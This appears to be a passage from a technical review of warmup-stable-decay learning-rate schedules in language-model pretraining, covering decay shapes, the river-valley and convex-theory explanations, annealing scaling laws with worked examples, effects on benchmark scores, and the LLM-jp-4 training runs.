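Researchers agree more about the shape of the decay, at least when it takes up around 20% of training. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from one pre-decay checkpoint of a 210-million-weight model, trained on 2.7 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate along many different curves over about 0.7 billion more. The loss closely followed the learning rate, falling early when the curve dropped early and only near the end when the curve stayed high. The final loss also varied with the shape, and the two best shapes were "one minus square root" and a straight line from 70% of the peak to zero.

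To explain the ranking, they repeated each decay with the same text in different orders and compared the results with a reference model from longer training. Write $m_i$ for the model from order $i$, $\bar m$ for the model whose weights are the average of all the $m_i$, and $m^{*}$ for the reference. The average shortfall in loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(m^{*}) = \underbrace{L(\bar m) - L(m^{*})}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

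The bias is what remains after averaging over the orders of the training text, and the variance is what comes from the particular order a model saw. Shapes that keep the learning rate high for longer have low bias, because the model keeps moving towards better weights, but high variance, because each batch still changes the weights a lot. Shapes that drop quickly have high bias and low variance. The two best shapes had the smallest sum of bias and variance.

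Dremov and colleagues also changed how quickly AdamW's running averages discount old gradients during the decay, and this moved the final loss by about as much as changing the shape did. The square-root shape was the best or close to the best across the reasonable settings. *WSM* (2025) compared shapes at a scale closer to that of commercial models. The developers of Ling-lite started from a checkpoint trained on 7 trillion tokens and ran several decays of 100 billion tokens on one dataset, changing only the shape. The square-root decay had the best benchmark scores.

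Even so, it is probably not the best possible curve. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) reports a computer search over schedule shapes for three small tasks, one of them language modelling. The good schedules all had a warmup and a decay, but none of the commonly used families was optimal. The best shape also depended strongly on weight decay, a separate setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Developers may lose little by ignoring such refinements. In the theory of *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, many shapes improve with training at the same best rate if the peak is well tuned and the final descent is fast enough.

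### The same fall on unchanged data

The training curves of the released MiniCPM models cannot show how much of the late fall in loss came from the learning rate, because the data changed at the same moment. Experiments that use the same data in the stable and decay phases can isolate the learning rate's effect. The 2024 tests did this, as did *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a study of the output layer of language models. The study decayed each model from three points in the run, after 80,000, 120,000 and 170,000 steps, over 5,000 or 10,000 steps each time, and found considerable gains during the decay phase.

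Well-tuned WSD and cosine runs can end with almost the same loss, so the late fall does not mean that a model trained with WSD learns more from the text overall. With the data held fixed, the schedule alone moves part of the gain to the end of the run.

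## The river-valley account: why loss falls when the learning rate falls

In the MiniCPM training curves, the loss hardly improved while the weights were moving a lot, then fell quickly once they moved less. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by treating the loss as a landscape, where each possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss at that setting is its height. They conjecture that pretraining moves through a steep-sided valley with a river at the bottom that runs gently downhill.

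Lasting progress comes from moving down the river. A high learning rate moves the model downstream quickly, but each batch of text gives a slightly wrong gradient, and large steps turn those errors into bounces off the valley's sides. These bounces keep the model above the river, which raises its measured loss. When the learning rate drops, the bounces shrink and the model settles closer to the river. The loss then falls fast, although the model had already travelled most of the distance downstream.

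### A valley with two directions

Two weights are enough to show the mechanism. Let $x$ be the distance from the river and $y$ the distance downstream, with the loss

$$L(x,y) = L_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2 - gy$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the valley's sides and $g$ the slope of the river. Suppose the model trains with the simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, at a learning rate $r$. The gradient in the steep direction carries random noise $\xi_t$ with variance $s^2$, so that

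$$x_{t+1} = x_t - r\,(h x_t + \xi_t) = (1-rh)\,x_t - r\,\xi_t$$

The slope pulls $x$ back towards the river and the noise pushes it away. At a constant rate these two effects reach a balance, in which the variance $v$ of $x$ stays the same from one step to the next:

$$v = (1-rh)^2 v + r^2 s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{r s^2}{h\,(2-rh)}$$

The average excess loss, meaning the height above the river, is then

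$$\tfrac{1}{2}hv = \frac{r s^2}{2\,(2-rh)} \approx \frac{r s^2}{4}$$

as long as $rh$ is small. The excess vanishes as $r$ goes to zero. It does not depend on the curvature, because steeper sides also make the bounces narrower and the two effects cancel out. In a model with many steep directions, the excesses add up. (The main theorem of Wen and colleagues has $rs^2/2$ for each steep direction, but the variance in their appendix gives $rs^2/4$.)

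Along the river, each step moves the model by $rg$ and lowers the loss by $rg^2$. Over the run, this movement lowers the loss by $g^2$ times the sum of the learning rates.

In this worked example, $L_0 = 3$, $h = 10$, $s^2 = 40$ and $g^2 = 0.002$, and the model trains for 10,000 steps.

| Schedule | Sum of learning rates | Loss on the river | Excess from bouncing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
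| Constant at 0.001 | 10 | 2.980 | 0.010 | 2.990 |
| Constant at 0.01 | 100 | 2.800 | 0.105 | 2.905 |
| 0.01 for 9,000 steps, then a straight line to zero | 95 | 2.810 | 0.009 | 2.819 |

The low constant rate keeps the model close to the river but takes it only a tenth as far. With the decay, the loss falls by 0.106 nats in the last 1,000 steps, compared with 0.020 in the previous 1,000. Progress along the river accounts for only 0.010 of that late fall, and the other 0.096 comes from reduced bouncing. A small excess loss remains at the end because tiny steps bring $x$ back too slowly to remove all the displacement left by the bouncing.

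Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, derived the same $rs^2/4$ and tested for it in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They ran 1,000-step decays to a range of final learning rates. Over most of the range, the loss rose linearly with the final rate, and the increase comes to 0.066 nats at the peak rate of 0.0006. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 rather than zero, which they attributed to a decay too fast for the bouncing to settle. They trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. For a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient, they found that the excess loss is still proportional to the learning rate.

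The formula also helps explain the two kinds of bias in mid-run losses. The excess loss is about the same across runs with the same peak rate and noise, which gives a level bias, but it differs across runs with different peak rates, which gives a trend bias. The proportionality is only approximate. In experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, raising the peak rate 32-fold increased the benefit of decay only 17-fold.

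### Less noise without a lower learning rate

If noise causes the excess, reducing the noise in another way should also lower the loss, as lowering the learning rate does. A larger batch reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over more text. The variance $s^2$ is inversely proportional to the batch size $B$, so the excess depends on $r/B$.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on small language models. In some runs they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in a single step, and in others they kept the rate constant and made the batch 16 times larger. The loss curves were nearly the same. Cutting the rate to a quarter and making the batch four times larger also gave the same curve, but cutting the rate to a quarter alone did not. All the changes that matched also slow progress along the river by a factor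 of 16 per token, so the result fits both parts of the account.

### Predictable and unpredictable text

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley arises because some text is much easier to predict than other text. When only one continuation is right, large steps towards it do no harm. But many words can follow a phrase such as "I am", and the model has to learn how often each one does. Each batch shifts the model's probabilities towards the words that happened to appear in it, so large steps keep the probabilities fluctuating around the right values.

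They tested the idea with an invented language of cities and their residents' names. If a share $P_j$ of a city's residents have name $j$, the curvature at the best setting of the weights, summed over the weights for that city, is

$$U = 1 - \sum_j P_j^2$$

In a city where 98% of residents are called Ken and 2% share one other name, $U$ is about 0.04. In a city with ten equally common names, it is 0.9, about 23 times as large. Unpredictable cities therefore form the valley's steep sides, and predictable ones form the river.

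A simple model trained on this language reproduced the sharp late fall in loss, mostly on the unpredictable cities. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences naming residents, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decay tended to help more on cities whose names were less predictable, with a moderate correlation of 0.388. On the predictable cities, the decayed model did slightly worse than the constant-rate model.

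Real text is much more varied than this language, and valleys probably have other sources besides unpredictable words. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports similar behaviour in an image classifier with only 334,000 weights.

### The straight line between raw and decayed weights

The valley itself has too many dimensions to draw, but researchers can measure the loss along a line through it. They take the weights of two checkpoints, mix them in different proportions and test each mixture:

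$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{raw}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{decayed}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that the loss falls smoothly from the raw weights to the decayed ones. Wen and colleagues found the same with a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights, using a raw checkpoint at 20 billion tokens and a branch whose learning rate decayed over the next 5 billion. When they instead mixed two raw checkpoints, from 20 and 25 billion tokens of the constant-rate run, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite sides of a valley. Belloni and colleagues repeated both measurements on a language model with 160 million weights and on their image classifier, and got the same two results.

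The line from the raw to the decayed weights crosses no ridge, so the decayed model lies lower in the same valley. But a smooth path between two sets of weights does not show that the two models have the same knowledge or abilities. According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), averaging a base model with its fine-tuned version can also improve results. Fine-tuning can nevertheless teach a model something new.

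Dremov and colleagues mapped the loss along two directions at once, one from the raw checkpoint to the decayed one and the other along ten further optimizer steps. The map showed a valley at the start of the decay, which had faded by the middle and become a simple basin by the end. The optimizer's steps were almost at right angles to the overall direction of travel. The team's work on decay shapes also split the final loss into bias and variance. The bias corresponds roughly to the distance still to cover downstream, and the variance to the bouncing from side to side. The two trade off because the model can hardly move downstream without also moving sideways.

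### Raising the learning rate again

Raising the learning rate on a decayed checkpoint usually makes the loss jump, but on the river-valley account this should only bring back the bouncing, without undoing the model's progress along the river. Wen and colleagues therefore tried continuing the main run directly from each decayed checkpoint, in a schedule they named WSD-S.

Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and ended the decays at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. Each decayed checkpoint had a loss within 0.006 nats of a separate cosine run of the same length. With the same total compute, WSD-S was slightly better than ordinary WSD in nearly every comparison, since it keeps the progress that each decay makes along the river. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, repeated cosine cycles ended with a loss about 0.04 nats higher than WSD-S. They suspect that a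 long time at a low learning rate harms later training, while a short decay does not.

### The same drop in convex theory

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, offer an explanation that needs no river. They start from a mathematical limit on how far a training run can end above the lowest possible loss. The limit applies to convex problems, whose landscape is a single bowl, possibly with kinks. For a constant learning rate at its best value it is

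$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_T)] - f^{*} \le \frac{DG}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}}, \qquad H_{T-1} = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{T-1} \approx \ln T + 0.58$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $D$ the distance from the starting point to the best one and $G$ a cap on the size of the gradients. If the run ends with a decay that takes up a fixed share of the steps, the logarithm disappears. With a 20% decay, the factor multiplying $DG/\sqrt{T}$ is about 2.7 however long the run is. Without decay it is 3.3 at 10,000 steps and 3.9 at a million.

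When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the limit step by step, it dropped suddenly as the decay began, and the curve closely resembled the loss curve of a real language model. The actual loss dropped in the same way on a convex problem with only two variables. The theory also predicted that the best peak learning rates for a full-length decay and a 20% decay would differ by a factor of two, which was almost exactly the difference measured in a language model with 124 million weights.

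The sudden drop appeared in the theory only if the gradients did not shrink towards zero during training. This agrees with the river-valley account, in which noise keeps the model moving however long it trains. Kinks in the loss can have the same effect, because a V-shaped valley is as steep near the bottom as higher up, so steps of a fixed size keep overshooting. Schaipp and colleagues leave open which of the two matters in practice, but the batch-size experiments of Zhou and colleagues suggest that it is noise.

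The theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent on convex problems, while language models train with AdamW on a landscape that is not convex. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the theory still fits so well. Belloni and colleagues partly explain this. At nearly all the checkpoints they sampled, the downhill direction pointed partly towards the final weights, as it would in a convex bowl, and AdamW's steps roughly followed it. *ScheduleFree+* points out that a river valley can also be convex, and the two-direction example above is one such valley. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and both favour a high learning rate for fast progress, then a low one to bring the loss down. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the valley account to momentum, the running average of past gradients that most optimizers use.

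### Revealed or newly learned?

Decay could raise a test score by revealing an ability that is already present in the path the weights have taken but that the bouncing hides. It could also raise the score by creating a new ability, which requires further learning from text.

Weight averaging gives the clearest evidence that decay reveals ability the model already has. Checkpoints from a constant-rate run lie on different sides of the valley, so their average lies closer to the river. Averaging involves no training steps, so it cannot teach the model anything new. In the 2024 experiments with 210 million weights, it recovered much but not all of the benefit of decay. The remaining gap could come from new learning during decay, or from including older checkpoints that had not travelled as far downstream.

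Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, trained a model with 124 million weights using AdamW at a constant learning rate, then gave its checkpoints a short decay that started at a tenth of the usual rate. The loss fell sharply, even though such small steps cover little distance along the river. The same decay did almost nothing for a model trained with Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights during training and so had left little bouncing to remove. When they chose its momentum setting badly, the bouncing returned and the decay helped again.

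But the model also learns some new things during decay, because it keeps moving downstream. In the worked example, this accounted for about a tenth of the late fall in loss. The share grows with the length of the decay, and much ordinary learning happens during decay in a run like Puro-2B, which spent most of its tokens there. Belloni and colleagues also found that the path turned towards steeper directions as the decay began, and they suggest that smaller steps let the model follow directions it could not follow before. This could be new learning, but the model also moves in steep directions as it settles down from the valley's sides, so the measurement does not separate the two.

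Studies of model internals have not settled the matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, before and after its annealing phase. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 27% to 60% on a set of easy science questions. The parts of the network that mattered for some tasks also changed. However, the annealing phase also switched to curated data, which the paper names as the likely cause of these apparent new abilities. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), internal change slowed during annealing, but the data mixture again changed at the same time. Dremov and colleagues looked for internal changes while keeping the data unchanged, but reached no useful conclusion.

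When the data mixture stays the same, most of the fall in loss from a short decay probably reveals progress the model had already made. This evidence concerns loss in small models, and nobody has shown the same for dangerous abilities in large ones. An ability that is hidden before the decay is no safer, because anyone who has several raw checkpoints can average them with almost no compute, and anyone who has one can run a short decay. Averaging can't bring out what the model would learn from a new data mixture, so an evaluator who wants to include that has to run a decay branch on the planned data.

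A revealed gain can still look like a sudden new ability on a test. Suppose a task requires one specific 20-token answer, and decay lowers the average loss on those tokens by 0.05 nats. The whole answer becomes $e^{20 \times 0.05} \approx 2.7$ times as likely, which would raise a success rate from 10% to 27%.

A lower loss also does not raise every ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. In the invented language, the model got slightly worse on the predictable cities with decay even as the overall loss fell. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives scores for a model with 72 billion weights just before and after an annealing phase of about 14 billion tokens. MMLU rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, but HellaSwag fell from 81.4% to 80.6%, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 82.2% to 81.6%. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by 0.4 points or less. The falls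 are small, and the phase also prepared the model for post-training, so the learning rate may not explain all the changes.

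## Annealing laws: estimating the late gain with numbers

The river-valley account explains why the loss falls as the learning rate falls, but not how much it falls in a particular run. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a formula that estimates this by predicting the loss at every step from the learning-rate schedule. The Chinchilla law predicts only the loss at the end of a finished run.

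### Two areas under the learning-rate curve

The formula is

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i, \qquad S_2=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, and $L_0$, $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that developers fit to measured loss curves. $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have travelled. The first two terms describe ordinary progress, fast at first and then slower and slower towards a floor at $L_0$.

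$S_2$ measures the accumulated decay. A drop in the learning rate adds its own size to $S_2$ at once, $\lambda$ times its size at the next step, $\lambda^2$ times at the one after, and so on. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the value used throughout the paper, each drop eventually adds about 1,000 times its size, 63% of it in the first 1,000 steps. If the rate never changes, $S_2$ is zero. If the rate goes back up, $S_2$ shrinks and the predicted loss jumps.

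Tissue and colleagues added this memory because the loss lagged behind the learning rate in their experiments. When they lowered the rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They suspected AdamW's running averages, but changing how quickly the average of squared gradients decays did not change the lag, and they did not find the cause.

The main test used a model with 594 million weights, excluding token embeddings. The formula was fitted to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. It then predicted full loss curves for 60,000-step runs on schedules not used in the fit, including WSD and a schedule that rose and fell several times. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats. In a separate test, a fit to 30,000-step runs of a model with 1.7 billion weights closely predicted the decay phase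 of a 350,000-step run.

### A worked example

The fit for the 594-million-weight model was

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$$

with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. Take a run of 60,000 steps whose learning rate falls in a straight line to zero over the last 12,000, and count the warmup at the full rate, as the paper does. At step 48,000, $S_1$ is 48,000 × 0.0002 = 9.6. The decay phase adds another 1.2, half of what the same number of steps would add at the peak. For $S_2$, the rate drops by the same small amount at each of the 12,000 steps, so

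$$S_2 = \frac{0.0002}{12{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{12{,}000}\frac{1-0.999^{\,i}}{1-0.999} \approx 0.183$$

| Point in training | $S_1$ | $0.429\,S_1^{-0.550}$ | $0.411\,S_2$ | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 24,000, stable phase | 4.8 | 0.181 | 0 | 2.809 |
| Step 48,000, stable phase | 9.6 | 0.124 | 0 | 2.752 |
| Step 60,000, after decay | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 2.669 |
| Step 60,000, constant rate | 12.0 | 0.109 | 0 | 2.737 |
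| Step 365,000, constant rate | 73.0 | 0.041 | 0 | 2.669 |

The loss falls by 0.083 nats in the last fifth of the run, more than the 0.057 nats over the previous two fifths. About 0.075 of the 0.083 nats comes from $S_2$.

Without any decay, the model would need roughly 365,000 steps to reach the same loss, about six times as many. That estimate extrapolates to runs 18 times as long as those used to fit the formula. It is also very sensitive to the floor $L_0$, because the loss curve is almost flat by then. Moving $L_0$ up or down by 0.005 nats, about the formula's mean error, while keeping the target loss fixed changes the estimate to about 463,000 or 295,000 steps, respectively.

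The multiple also depends on the length of the run. On a 20,000-step run with the same proportions, the formula gives a final loss of 2.778, which a run at a constant rate would reach after about 34,000 steps, or 1.7 times as many. Longer runs get larger multiples mainly because their loss curves are flatter, so a given fall in loss takes more steps. A claim that decay is worth "six times the training" is therefore incomplete without the run length.

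### Where the first law breaks down

In the formula, $S_2$ keeps growing after the learning rate reaches zero, so the predicted loss falls even though the weights can no longer change. Tissue and colleagues noticed this flaw and tried a correction, but it hardly changed the fit on their data.

The flaw matters more if a developer uses the formula to design a schedule. Raising $\eta_k$ slightly adds the same amount to $S_1$ at any step, but subtracts $\lambda^{s-k}$ times that amount from $S_2$, a penalty that grows from tiny early in the run to large at the end. The lowest predicted loss therefore comes from holding the peak rate up to some step and then cutting it straight to zero. With the constants above, a 60,000-step run would spend roughly its last 4,300 steps without updating the weights, yet its predicted loss would be 2.661, lower than that of the linear decay.

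For ordinary schedules, though, the formula has made at least one useful prediction, that the "one minus square root" decay would beat a cosine-shaped decay when the decay phase is short and do worse when it is long. Tissue and colleagues then trained models for 50,000 steps and found the square-root shape ahead with a 10% decay phase and behind with a 50% one. The square-root shape's good results in other experiments come mostly from decay phases of around 20%.

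### The multi-power law

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* keeps the power law in $S_1$, with the warmup's learning rates included in the sum, and replaces $C\,S_2$ with

$$\mathrm{LD}(t) = B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t)\right)^{-\beta}\right], \qquad S_k(t)=\sum_{\tau=k}^{t}\eta_\tau$$

Each drop in the learning rate has its own term. The square bracket rises from near zero towards one, so the loss reduction from a drop approaches $B$ times the drop's size. How quickly the bracket rises depends on $S_k$, the sum of the learning rates since the drop. That sum stops growing when the learning rate reaches zero, so there is no further gain once the weights are frozen.

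This form came from runs with a single abrupt cut. In one, the learning rate stayed at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then fell to 0.00009. Its loss advantage over a constant-rate run at the same $S_1$ grew from zero to about 0.09 nats and then levelled off. In the valley picture, the bouncing has by then shrunk to the width the new rate allows.

The levelling-off was slower than the exponential approach that a fixed $\lambda$ implies. A power law fitted it better, perhaps because the weights settle quickly in steep directions and slowly in gentle ones. The paper derives a similar law for a bowl-shaped landscape with a suitable mixture of steepness and noise. In that derivation, $B$ is a quarter of the noise variance summed over all directions, the same factor as in the two-direction valley.

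The two laws differ more in form than in accuracy. Both were fitted to the same three runs of 16,000 to 24,000 steps and tested on unseen schedules of up to 72,000 steps. For a model with 400 million weights, the mean error was 0.0053 nats for the multi-power law and 0.0071 for the earlier one, and the worst errors were 0.7% and 1.0% of the loss. Changing only the random seed moved a small model's loss by about 0.001 nats, so both laws leave some real variation unexplained. The multi-power law becomes less accurate at high peak learning rates and on long runs.

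Its advantage is clearer in schedule design. A computer search considered all schedules that never raise the rate and chose the one with the lowest predicted final loss. That schedule stays at the peak for a long stretch, then decays over roughly the last quarter of the run. It is close to WSD, although the fit had used no WSD runs. During the decay, the rate approximately follows $(1-\tau)^{1.5}$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. A quarter of the way through the decay, the rate is 65% of the peak, between the values for the linear and square-root shapes. In real training, the schedule beat cosine by more than 0.02 nats and tuned WSD schedules by less. The search held the peak at 0.0003, so it does not show how long the decay should be at other peaks.

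Theory gives some support for the shape. In the solvable model of *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026), the best schedule for hard problems keeps the learning rate at its highest stable value and then anneals it. While developing Puro-2B, Luo and colleagues applied the multi-power form to an effective learning rate for a single group of weights.

### A gain that varies with size, batch and data

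Later work has mostly tried to make the laws transfer between settings. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) revised the memory term and fitted the law to both ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A fit to cosine runs predicted WSD loss curves with errors of 0.4% to 0.8%, and a fit to WSD runs predicted cosine curves more accurately, with errors of 0.2% to 0.5%. At a loss of 2.7, an error of 0.8% is about 0.02 nats, a quarter of the late fall in loss in the worked example.

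Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) took a similar approach to batch size in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*. They replaced the learning rate with two quantities, the running sum $S_1$ and the ratio of batch size to learning rate. Schedules with the same ratio at each value of $S_1$ gave nearly the same loss curve, whether they varied the batch size or the learning rate. A law fitted to a stepwise schedule then predicted the loss curve of a WSD run without refitting. The experiments used a 300-million-parameter model and plain stochastic gradient descent, so the result may not carry over unchanged to AdamW.

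A harder problem is that the constants vary between training setups. von Rütte and colleagues found a fixed 2.45% gain for diffusion language models and concluded that decay was unnecessary for deriving scaling laws. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tested this on conventional models with 47 million to 1.7 billion weights, trained on up to 300 billion tokens with a 20% decay. The gain grew with the learning rate, model size and training length, and generally shrank with larger batches. A constant gain would have let them skip the decay runs, which took up about 79% of their compute.

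Decay also changed the best learning rate. The lowest rate tested, 0.00025, always gave the lowest raw loss, but the lowest decayed loss came at rates up to four times higher. *ArchSpace* (2026) similarly reports that training recipes changed rank during the decay. Ajroldi and colleagues leave open how to build these dependencies into a formula.

Tissue and colleagues had already made a start by multiplying $C\,S_2$ by $N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, because larger models gained more from decay in their experiments. In November 2026, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, added the data mixture. They trained language models on text, continued on a mixture of text and captioned images, and wrote the gain from decay as

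$$H\,N^{-\zeta}\left(1+b\,\frac{kR}{kR+1-R}\right)S_2$$

where $R$ is the share of image-caption tokens in the mixture and $H$, $\zeta$, $b$ and $k$ are constants, fitted separately for each kind of loss. $S_2$ covers only the second stage of training, with $\lambda = 0.996$.

On text, $\zeta$ was negative, so larger models gained more. Decay also reversed a substantial part of the increase in text loss that came from having little text in the mixture. On captions, the gain did not depend on model size and shrank slightly as the share of captions rose. The same decay can therefore improve a model by different amounts on different kinds of data. An evaluator interested in code or biology would need to fit the law to loss on that material, since the gain there may be larger or smaller than the gain on general web text.

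### From loss to benchmark scores

All these laws predict loss, but a smooth change in loss can produce a very different change in a benchmark score. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when its margin, the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, is above zero. A change in the model therefore affects the score only on questions where the margin crosses zero.

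Suppose decay raises every margin by 0.05 nats, on two invented benchmarks whose margins follow a bell curve:

| Margins before decay | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.5, standard deviation 1 | 31% | 33% |
| Mean −0.025, standard deviation 0.05 | 31% | 69% |

In the first case, the questions vary widely in difficulty and few are near the boundary. In the second, they are almost equally hard, so many cross it together and the score jumps. In a third possible case, decay makes the correct option and the tempting wrong one more probable by the same factor, so the loss on the correct answers falls but the score does not change.

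Written answers behave differently because every token has to be right. The 2.7-fold gain in the earlier 20-token example would raise a 10% success rate to 27%, which looks like a jump. If the rate starts at 0.01%, it rises only to 0.027%, and a 500-question test would usually show no correct answers either before or after the gain.

Measured results are just as uneven. The schedule that the multi-power law produced had a lower loss than cosine, and its score rose by 2.2 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 0.6 on HellaSwag, and fell by 0.1 on PIQA. In the vision-language experiments, text benchmarks followed text loss closely, but image benchmarks did not follow caption loss. Adding the images later in training lowered the caption loss of a model with a billion weights from 0.966 to 0.903 nats, while its accuracy on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about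 pictures, went from 70.6% to 70.9%. (The learning rate was constant there, so the example concerns the link between loss and scores in general.)

How well loss predicts benchmark rankings depends heavily on the text used to measure it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with 80 billion weights, compared the ranking of models by loss with their ranking by average benchmark score. The two rankings agreed only 42% of the time when the loss was measured on held-out training documents, and 93% of the time when it was measured on a selected set of benchmark data. In *ArchSpace*, the recipe with the lowest loss was not the best on any of the benchmarks shown, though several of those scores were within a few points of the 25% expected from guessing, so noise may account for some of the disagreement.

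Other researchers predict scores directly, without a learning-rate term. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) says the usual method first predicts the log-probability of the correct answers from compute, then predicts accuracy from that log-probability. It replaces both steps with a single power law for the logarithm of accuracy, fitted to the final checkpoint of each run. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts the rate at which models solve problems, and finds the forecasts useful when the fitted models are within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Because compute hardly changes during a short decay, a law based on compute alone would give nearly the same score to the checkpoints before and after the decay.

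A developer could combine the two lines of work by fitting an annealing law to the loss on benchmark answers, predicting that loss after decay, and converting it into a score. This would work only if models with equal loss on those answers score equally, whether they reached that loss through decay or through longer training, and there is little evidence on that so far. For now, running the decay and testing the result is more dependable. Liu and colleagues did this for LLM-jp-4, and scores rose sharply once the decay began, most of all on problems that take several written steps to solve.

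## LLM-jp-4: benchmark scores before and after each decay

Controlled studies of the decay phase, such as the one by Dremov and colleagues, have mostly measured loss, often in models with well under a billion weights. The LLM-jp-4 team tracked benchmark scores through several decays of a model with 8.6 billion weights, and documented the training data before and after each one.

A centre at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo trains models as part of LLM-jp, an open research community, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"*. LLM-jp-4 8B is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion of its 32 billion weights for each token. Both were pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, 6.3 trillion in Phase 1 and 4.2 trillion in Phase 2, and then went through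 mid-training and post-training.

### Why the team chose WSD

The team chose WSD to make the run easier to manage, the purpose Suzuki (2025) gave in *大規模言語モデルの事前学習と中間学習*, a talk on the project's pretraining and mid-training. They did not choose it to get a better model. The flexible end date suited the project, which was still improving its data while the models trained. Liu and colleagues also wanted to compare checkpoints at several training lengths, which is awkward with a cosine schedule.

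Suzuki also listed two drawbacks of keeping the learning rate high. Training can become unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss, and the finished model's quality is harder to predict because the loss stays high until the decay.

The team first tested WSD on 100,000-step runs, with decays starting at step 80,000, 90,000 or 95,000. WSD could match cosine, which was enough for the team to adopt it. The decay that started at step 80,000 ended with a lower loss than cosine.

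### Four decays of the 8B model

The first branch began about 900,000 steps into Phase 1, and its learning rate fell from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps. A second and third branch followed at million-step intervals. The table gives the timing of these decays and of the one that ended Phase 2, calculated from the step counts and batch sizes.

| Decay | Start (trillion tokens) | End (trillion tokens) | Steps | Share of pretraining up to its end |
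|---|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 1.89 | 2.10 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Second branch | 3.98 | 4.19 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Third branch, end of Phase 1 | 6.08 | 6.29 | 100,000 | 3.3% |
| End of Phase 2 | 10.07 | 10.49 | 50,000 | 4% |

The last decay took up 50,000 of the 500,000 steps (10%) in Phase 2. Batches were four times as large by then, so the decay covered about 0.42 trillion tokens, twice as many as each Phase 1 branch. The mixture-of-experts model decayed over the same numbers of tokens at the end of each phase.

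Liu and colleagues made at least one more branch, from step 200,000 to step 250,000 of Phase 2, and started 16 short trials of mid-training data from its decayed checkpoint. Branches like these require extra compute, which *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) avoided by averaging recent checkpoints instead.

### How the scores moved

The team tracked the models with two benchmark suites, llm-jp-eval and the Swallow evaluation. In Phase 1, the 8B model's scores rose steadily along the main run, and they rose quickly in each of the three branches once the decay began.

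In phase 2, scores again improved gradually until about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. The rise was especially large on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and on BBH with chain of thought, a set of hard reasoning tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues plot these rises but give no values in the text.

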